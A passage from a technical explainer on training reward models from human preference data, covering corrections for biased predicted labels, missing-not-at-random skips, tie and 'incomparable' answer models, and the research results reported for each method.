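update = a × human answers + b × predicted labels on unanswered pairs + (1 − a − b) × predicted labels on answered pairs

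With a = 1, this is the unbiased correction with weight b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model trains on predicted labels alone. In between, the update carries a share 1 − a of the predicted labels' bias. Write B for the size of that bias and S/n for the variance that remains after the best unbiased correction. With many predicted labels, the best choice is

a = B² ÷ (B² + S/n)

The expected squared error is then a × S/n, so it is always below that of the unbiased method unless the bias is infinite.

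The same formula applies to the estimate of A's share. At 80% agreement, the best unbiased correction has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the reward model overstates A's share by 6 points, a is 0.92, and accepting some bias barely reduces the typical error. If it overstates the share by only 2 points, a is 0.56, and the typical error falls from 1.8 to 1.3 points. But with 500 answers, the developer can measure the bias only to within about 2 points, and so couldn't reliably tell a 2-point bias from none.

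ABC-Align estimates these quantities during training. It compares the two halves of each batch of human answers so that chance errors don't count as bias, and it keeps adjusting a and b.

In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final scoring layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, using human labels for 5% of 80,000 pairs. Four other models labeled the rest. The table compares ABC-Align with training on the human labels alone, training on all the labels without correction, and PP-SSL, a 2025 method that applies the unbiased correction at every step.

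| Source of the predicted labels | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Mixed | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Unlike the tests of DB-DPO, this one includes a baseline trained on human labels alone, with the missing labels left out. Compared with that baseline, adding uncorrected predicted labels with 66% agreement made the reward model slightly worse, and adding random labels made it much worse. With PP-SSL, the labels with 66% agreement instead improved the reward model by four points, and the method avoided the loss from random labels.

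ABC-Align's last result is suspicious because labels from an untrained scoring layer, which carry no information about what people prefer, appear to add five points. The method also scored higher with the 74% labels than with the 82% labels. Something other than the information in the labels must be helping, perhaps by reducing overfitting to the human answers, and it may also explain part of the advantage in the other rows.

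A separate test compared the methods on labels that a program had flipped at random 10% of the time. ABC-Align reached about 68%, and PP-SSL reached 67% with its best fixed weight but only 64% when the weight was tuned automatically. Much of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from tuning. All three figures are well below the 77% that ABC-Align scored elsewhere with fewer human labels and more flipped labels, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

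Frankel and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on about 60,000 pairs, again with 10% of the predicted labels flipped at random. With human labels for 5% of the pairs, ABC-Align ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for mixed labels and 64% for human labels alone. Even with 30% of the pairs labelled, human labels alone reached 68%. But random flips are an easy test because they don't favour one kind of answer.

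Su, Zhou and Huang (2026) propose a simpler safeguard in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*. They use the human-labelled data to learn how to estimate the actual answer from each predicted label, and replace the predicted labels with these estimates. They then train several versions with different weights and keep the one that does best on held-out human answers. One version uses only human labels, so the developer can still leave the gaps empty if that works best. The method is designed for predicting numbers, and they demonstrate it on counts of homeless people, but the same selection step would work for a reward model.

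### Skipped pairs have nothing to correct against

All these corrections depend on knowing how pairs were selected for human answers. If a program picks pairs at random, every pair has the same chance of selection. If it picks some kinds of pair more often, the developer can correct for that by weighting each answer by one divided by its pair's chance of selection. An answer to a pair with a 5% chance then counts ten times as much as an answer to a pair with a 50% chance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to rank language models.

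When people skip pairs, the chance that a given pair gets a human answer is unknown. The correction then assumes that the model's errors are the same on skipped pairs as on answered ones. This assumption fails when answers are missing not at random.

In the earlier example of a fluent but wrong answer (A) and a correct but technical one (B), skips raised A's share of the human answers from 40% to 57%. If the reward model also gives A a 57% chance of being preferred, its predictions match the human answers on average, so the correction leaves the estimate at 57%. Collecting more answers in the same way would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

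The developer can fix this by asking again about a random sample of the skipped pairs. Suppose annotators see 1,000 random pairs, skip 200, and choose A in 55% of the 800 they answer. The developer gives a random 50 of the skipped pairs to an expert with more time, who chooses A in 40% of them. Each of the expert's answers represents four skipped pairs, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40% = 52%. Its standard error is about 2.0 points. The 800 answers alone have a smaller standard error of 1.8 points, but they overstate A's share by an estimated 3 points.

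The same 50 answers can correct the reward model's guesses on skipped pairs. If the model favours A in 60% of these pairs, the correction is −20 points. The standard error of that correction is about 8 points if the model agrees with the expert on about 65% of the pairs. Fifty answers are enough to detect a large bias on skipped pairs but not a small one. In training, each answer would count four times in the corrected loss, which makes the updates noisier.

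Humans also have to keep labelling a random sample for as long as the predicted labels are in use. Sargent and colleagues prove a related result for rankings, showing that unless the AI judge is perfect, the estimates remain reliable only if some random human sampling continues. A reward model also needs fresh samples because the policy keeps producing new behaviour, and a correction measured on its old behaviour may no longer apply.

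An expert doesn't always give the answer the annotator would have given. This matters little when the annotator skipped a technical text because it took too long to check, since the expert can find out which answer is correct. It matters more when the choice depends on taste. The developer could then return the pair to the original annotator with a longer clip or a clearer question. If the annotator skips it again, the developer still has no human answer to correct the guess with, and the annotator may not have a preference.

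## Treating a tie or a skip as information

When an annotator calls a tie or skips a pair, that response still contains information, and a reward model can train on it instead of on a guessed winner. A tie usually suggests the two options are close. A skip is harder to use because it can mean that each option is better in its own way, that both are bad, or that the annotator has no preference. Training on a misinterpreted tie or skip can do as much harm as training on a wrongly guessed winner.

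### Ties and the smallest difference people notice

The usual label for a tie, (0.5, 0.5), counts it as half a win for each side. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 to give ties a probability of their own. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. Write d for the score difference R(A) − R(B). Then

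P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The new parameter θ is at least 1, and its natural logarithm is the threshold. When θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When θ = 3, two equally good options tie half the time.

The pair from the first section has a score difference of 0.8. With θ = 3, A has a 43% chance of winning, B has a 13% chance, and the chance of a tie is 44%. The table compares how strongly each answer affects the score difference.

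| Annotator's answer | Bradley–Terry, ties as half and half | Tie model, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | widens it, 0.31 | widens it, 0.57 |
| B is better | narrows it, 0.69 | narrows it, 0.87 |
| Tie | narrows it, 0.19 | narrows it, 0.30 |

A win counts for more in the tie model because the annotator could have called a tie and didn't.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when people would like to call a tie but have to name a winner. They assume that people then choose at random. With unlimited data, an ordinary reward model learns

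measured difference = d + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d)) ]

With θ = 3, a true difference of 0.8 shrinks to 0.61. The two options stay in the right order, but close pairs lose about a quarter of their difference. Pairs that are farther apart lose a smaller proportion, and the reduction is never more than 0.51. Half-and-half labels shrink the differences as much as coin flips do, because both have the same average effect on training. Hard predicted labels exaggerate the differences instead.

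The assumption that people choose at random is doubtful. In the HelpSteer2 project, direct comparison often showed a consistent preference between responses that people had rated equally helpful. If forced choices contain that much information, the loss is smaller than the formula gives.

The experiments with the tie model are encouraging but indirect. When the true reward was known, the tie model measured score differences more accurately, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. Liu and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to undo the shrinkage in a dataset of human choices without ties. A small language model then picked the preferred response 60.4% of the time, up from 53.3%.

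To get a dataset with ties, the researchers asked two language models to mark the equal pairs. One marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs and the other marked 3,553, both far below the share of draws in the Arena datasets. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was clearest when every pair was a tie. That comparison favoured the tie model, because ordinary DPO had to learn a winner from pairs that a judge considered equal. The paper names the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation.

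Chen, Yang and colleagues made their ties from machine translations. They used a program to score 32 translations of each sentence, then paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie. When they added the ties to ordinary DPO as wins for the slightly better translation, quality fell. It didn't fall when they treated them as ties, using either Rao and Kupper's formula or a similar one that Davidson published in 1970. The ties also kept the policy closer to the original model. These results are evidence against naming a winner on close pairs, but they don't show that a tie model is better than half-and-half labels.

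Whether ties are labeled half-and-half or left out seems to matter little. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two approaches in models that learn to predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties lowered the error of a basic method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margin of error, which fits B-Pref's finding that ties and skips do little harm.

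Developers have also begun to use the tie model itself. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with θ = 5, because the ordinary formula often gives the two videos in a tied pair quite different scores. But using a single θ means assuming that people are equally ready to call a tie on every question, and Tang and colleagues found fewer draws on the most subjective questions.

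Weak preferences can stay in the data too. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), the Llama 3 team had annotators grade their preferences at four strengths, then trained only on the top two and treated them the same. The paper instead links each grade to the probability that people in general would prefer that response, so "marginally better" becomes a soft label slightly above 0.5.

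### Skips as a conflict between objectives

If one car is faster and another is safer, an annotator who can't choose between them may be rational, since neither car is better in every respect. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fourth possible answer, "incomparable", alongside a preference for either option and a tie.

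Their reward model gives each option several scores, one for each objective. Each possible answer then gets a strength:

- **A is better:** half the sum of the score differences
- **B is better:** minus half that sum
- **Tie:** a constant α
- **Incomparable:** γ × √(number of objectives) × (standard deviation of the differences) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four strengths. The standard deviation is large when A leads on one objective and trails on another, and γ sets how much this conflict counts. The table uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the values from the paper's experiment.

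| A's lead in speed and safety | A better | B better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

An ordinary reward model that adds up the objectives can't distinguish the last two rows, because the total difference is zero in both. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also records both ties and ambiguous answers as 0.5. It handles conflicts by fixing how much each objective matters before the comparison.

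Allowing an "incomparable" answer makes training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score difference, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The loss for an "incomparable" answer has to be low both when A is much faster but less safe and when A is much slower but safer. Between these extremes the two options are equal, and the loss has to be higher there because a tie is more likely. In the example it is 0.45 at both extremes and 1.74 in the middle. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these basic properties can have a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

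Training may therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. The paper gives a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives, but the problem remains open for three.

Even perfect training can't fully separate the objectives. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, the developer can't tell from the answers which score belongs to which. With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives predict the same answers. The sum of the scores can always be recovered, so a policy that weights all objectives equally avoids this problem. The developer also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

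The only experiment uses a five-by-five grid, with a simulated expert that answers 5,000 comparisons according to the model itself. With two objectives, reaching a target and staying in the top row, training recovered the first almost exactly and the second up to a constant. When a third objective, avoiding obstacles, was added, part of the obstacle penalty ended up in the other two scores. The experiment illustrates the theory, but it doesn't show that real skips follow the model or that using them produces a better policy than dropping them.

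Drago and colleagues also point out that an annotator may find two options incomparable for other reasons, such as missing information or an ambiguous question. Their model covers only conflicts between objectives, so if an annotator skips a comparison because the pendulum has left the screen, the model would wrongly learn that the two clips trade one objective against another.

### Skips as a verdict that both options are bad

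The Chatbot Arena study by Chen and colleagues describes separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", which let voters reject both answers without implying which is better. A reward model could use such a rejection to learn a low score for each answer, rather than only the difference between their scores.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, do this with behaviour that they expect to be bad. Their method, SDP, works as follows:

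1. Record 50,000 steps of a policy that acts at random.
2. Label every step with the lowest reward the task allows.
3. Train the reward model to predict these labels, by minimising the squared error.
4. Give the same steps to the policy as experience, and let it practise briefly.
5. Start collecting human comparisons.

The practice in step 4 produces new behaviour, so annotators don't spend their first answers on clips that the reward model already scores low.

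Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. They also tested it with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 answers per run to teach a robot to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart. SDP beat PEBBLE on both tasks. This evidence is better than the evidence for most gap-filling methods, although the tasks were chosen because they need few answers.

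The minimum-reward labels work because a robot that moves at random earns almost nothing, so the lowest reward is only slightly too low. For segments in a skipped pair, it could be much too low. B-Pref's simulated annotator skips a pair when both segments are poor, but the one in *CLARIFY* skips when the two segments earn nearly the same reward, however good they are. If an annotator skipped two excellent backflips because they looked alike, minimum-reward labels would teach the reward model that an excellent backflip is as bad as a fall.

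A "both are bad" button removes that ambiguity, but choosing it means only that both answers fall below the annotator's standard, not that they are the worst possible answers. The Arena votes also show that standards rise over time. A gentler rule would lower the two scores only when they exceed some cut-off for acceptable answers.

### Answers without a settled preference

All these readings assume that the annotator has an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many annotators don't, even when they answer. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times.

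Two datasets of human ratings show a similar pattern. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses out of 100, and in 683 cases the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same each time. They judged that the annotator had no real attitude in 25 of them and had made up a preference on the spot in 14. These figures describe only the inconsistent cases.

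In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The errors didn't cancel out, because less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

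Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the inconsistent ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently. The ratings may also overstate the problem for reward models, because choosing the better of two responses is often easier than rating one from 0 to 100.

If annotators sometimes lack a settled preference even on questions they answer, they probably lack one more often on pairs they skip. Where an annotator has no preference, a predicted winner couldn't be right or wrong about it, but it would still change the scores.

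However, some people skip for reasons unrelated to the two options, such as being tired or out of time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists fatigue among the influences on preference labels. An annotator who stops ten minutes before the end of a session probably has preferences about the remaining pairs, and the reward model can predict those preferences about as well as it predicts answers to pairs that nobody was asked about.

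How much this helps depends on the share of skips caused by fatigue, regardless of what was in the pair. In the earlier example, the reward model was right on 88% of unasked pairs and 63.5% of skipped ones. If fatigue caused half of the skips, the model's guesses on skipped pairs would be right about 76% of the time. Fatigue would have to cause nearly nine in ten skips for accuracy to reach the rough break-even of 85%. Tired people may also skip long or difficult texts first, and those skips would depend on the pair.

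A developer can try to tell the cases apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same question again later, in different words or with the options in a different order. If an annotator skipped a pair but chose the same option on two later days, that would suggest they had a preference. Asking annotators why they skipped a pair would take less work, although they may not always know.

### Learning from unanswered pairs without naming a winner

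A model can also learn from unanswered pairs without predicting which segment would win. *CLARIFY* trains a network to turn each segment into a list of numbers that gives its position on a map. Training moves two segments closer together if the annotator skipped the pair and further apart if the annotator chose a winner. It also moves winners closer to other winners and losers closer to other losers. *CLARIFY* then uses distances on this map to choose new pairs that the annotator is likely to find easy to compare.

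With a simulated annotator that skipped close pairs, this method gave the best average result in 17 of 18 conditions, though some leads were small. On a dial-turning task, the annotator could answer 76% of the pairs this method chose, compared with 32% for OPRL, which selects the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

People also found the questions easier. They gave 100 answers per run to teach the Walker robot, with three runs for each method.

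| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Policy's score | 421 | 266 |

The rule that uses skipped pairs contributed only part of the gain. Adding it to the rule for winners and losers raised the success rate from 71% to 78% on the dial task and from 62% to 68% on Sweep Into. The skip rule also uses answered pairs, so these increases aren't due to skips alone.

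CLARIFY treats every skip as a sign that two segments are alike, which would be wrong for the fast car and the safe car. But it uses the map only to choose which questions to ask. A misread skip may therefore waste some of the annotator's time, whereas a wrong predicted label changes the reward itself.

*Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* trains an inner layer of the reward model so that the distance between two situations matches the number of actions the policy takes to get from one to the other. Any recorded behaviour can supply these distances, including segments from skipped pairs, so the method doesn't need to interpret skips.

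The method also has a second rule, which assumes that people would prefer any clip they haven't seen and moves its rewards towards those of known winners. This is also a guess about the annotator, and a bold one while the policy is still learning. With both rules and 1,000 answers, a four-legged robot scored as well as one trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE reached less than half that score. On Sweep Into, the success rate was close to 100%. The distance rule alone also beat PEBBLE in both tasks, so the gains don't depend entirely on the guess.

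Two tasks are limited evidence, but the rerun at Apple supports the same conclusion. There, learning to predict what happens after each action helped more than SURF's predicted labels did. None of these experiments tested the approach on pairs that real people had skipped.
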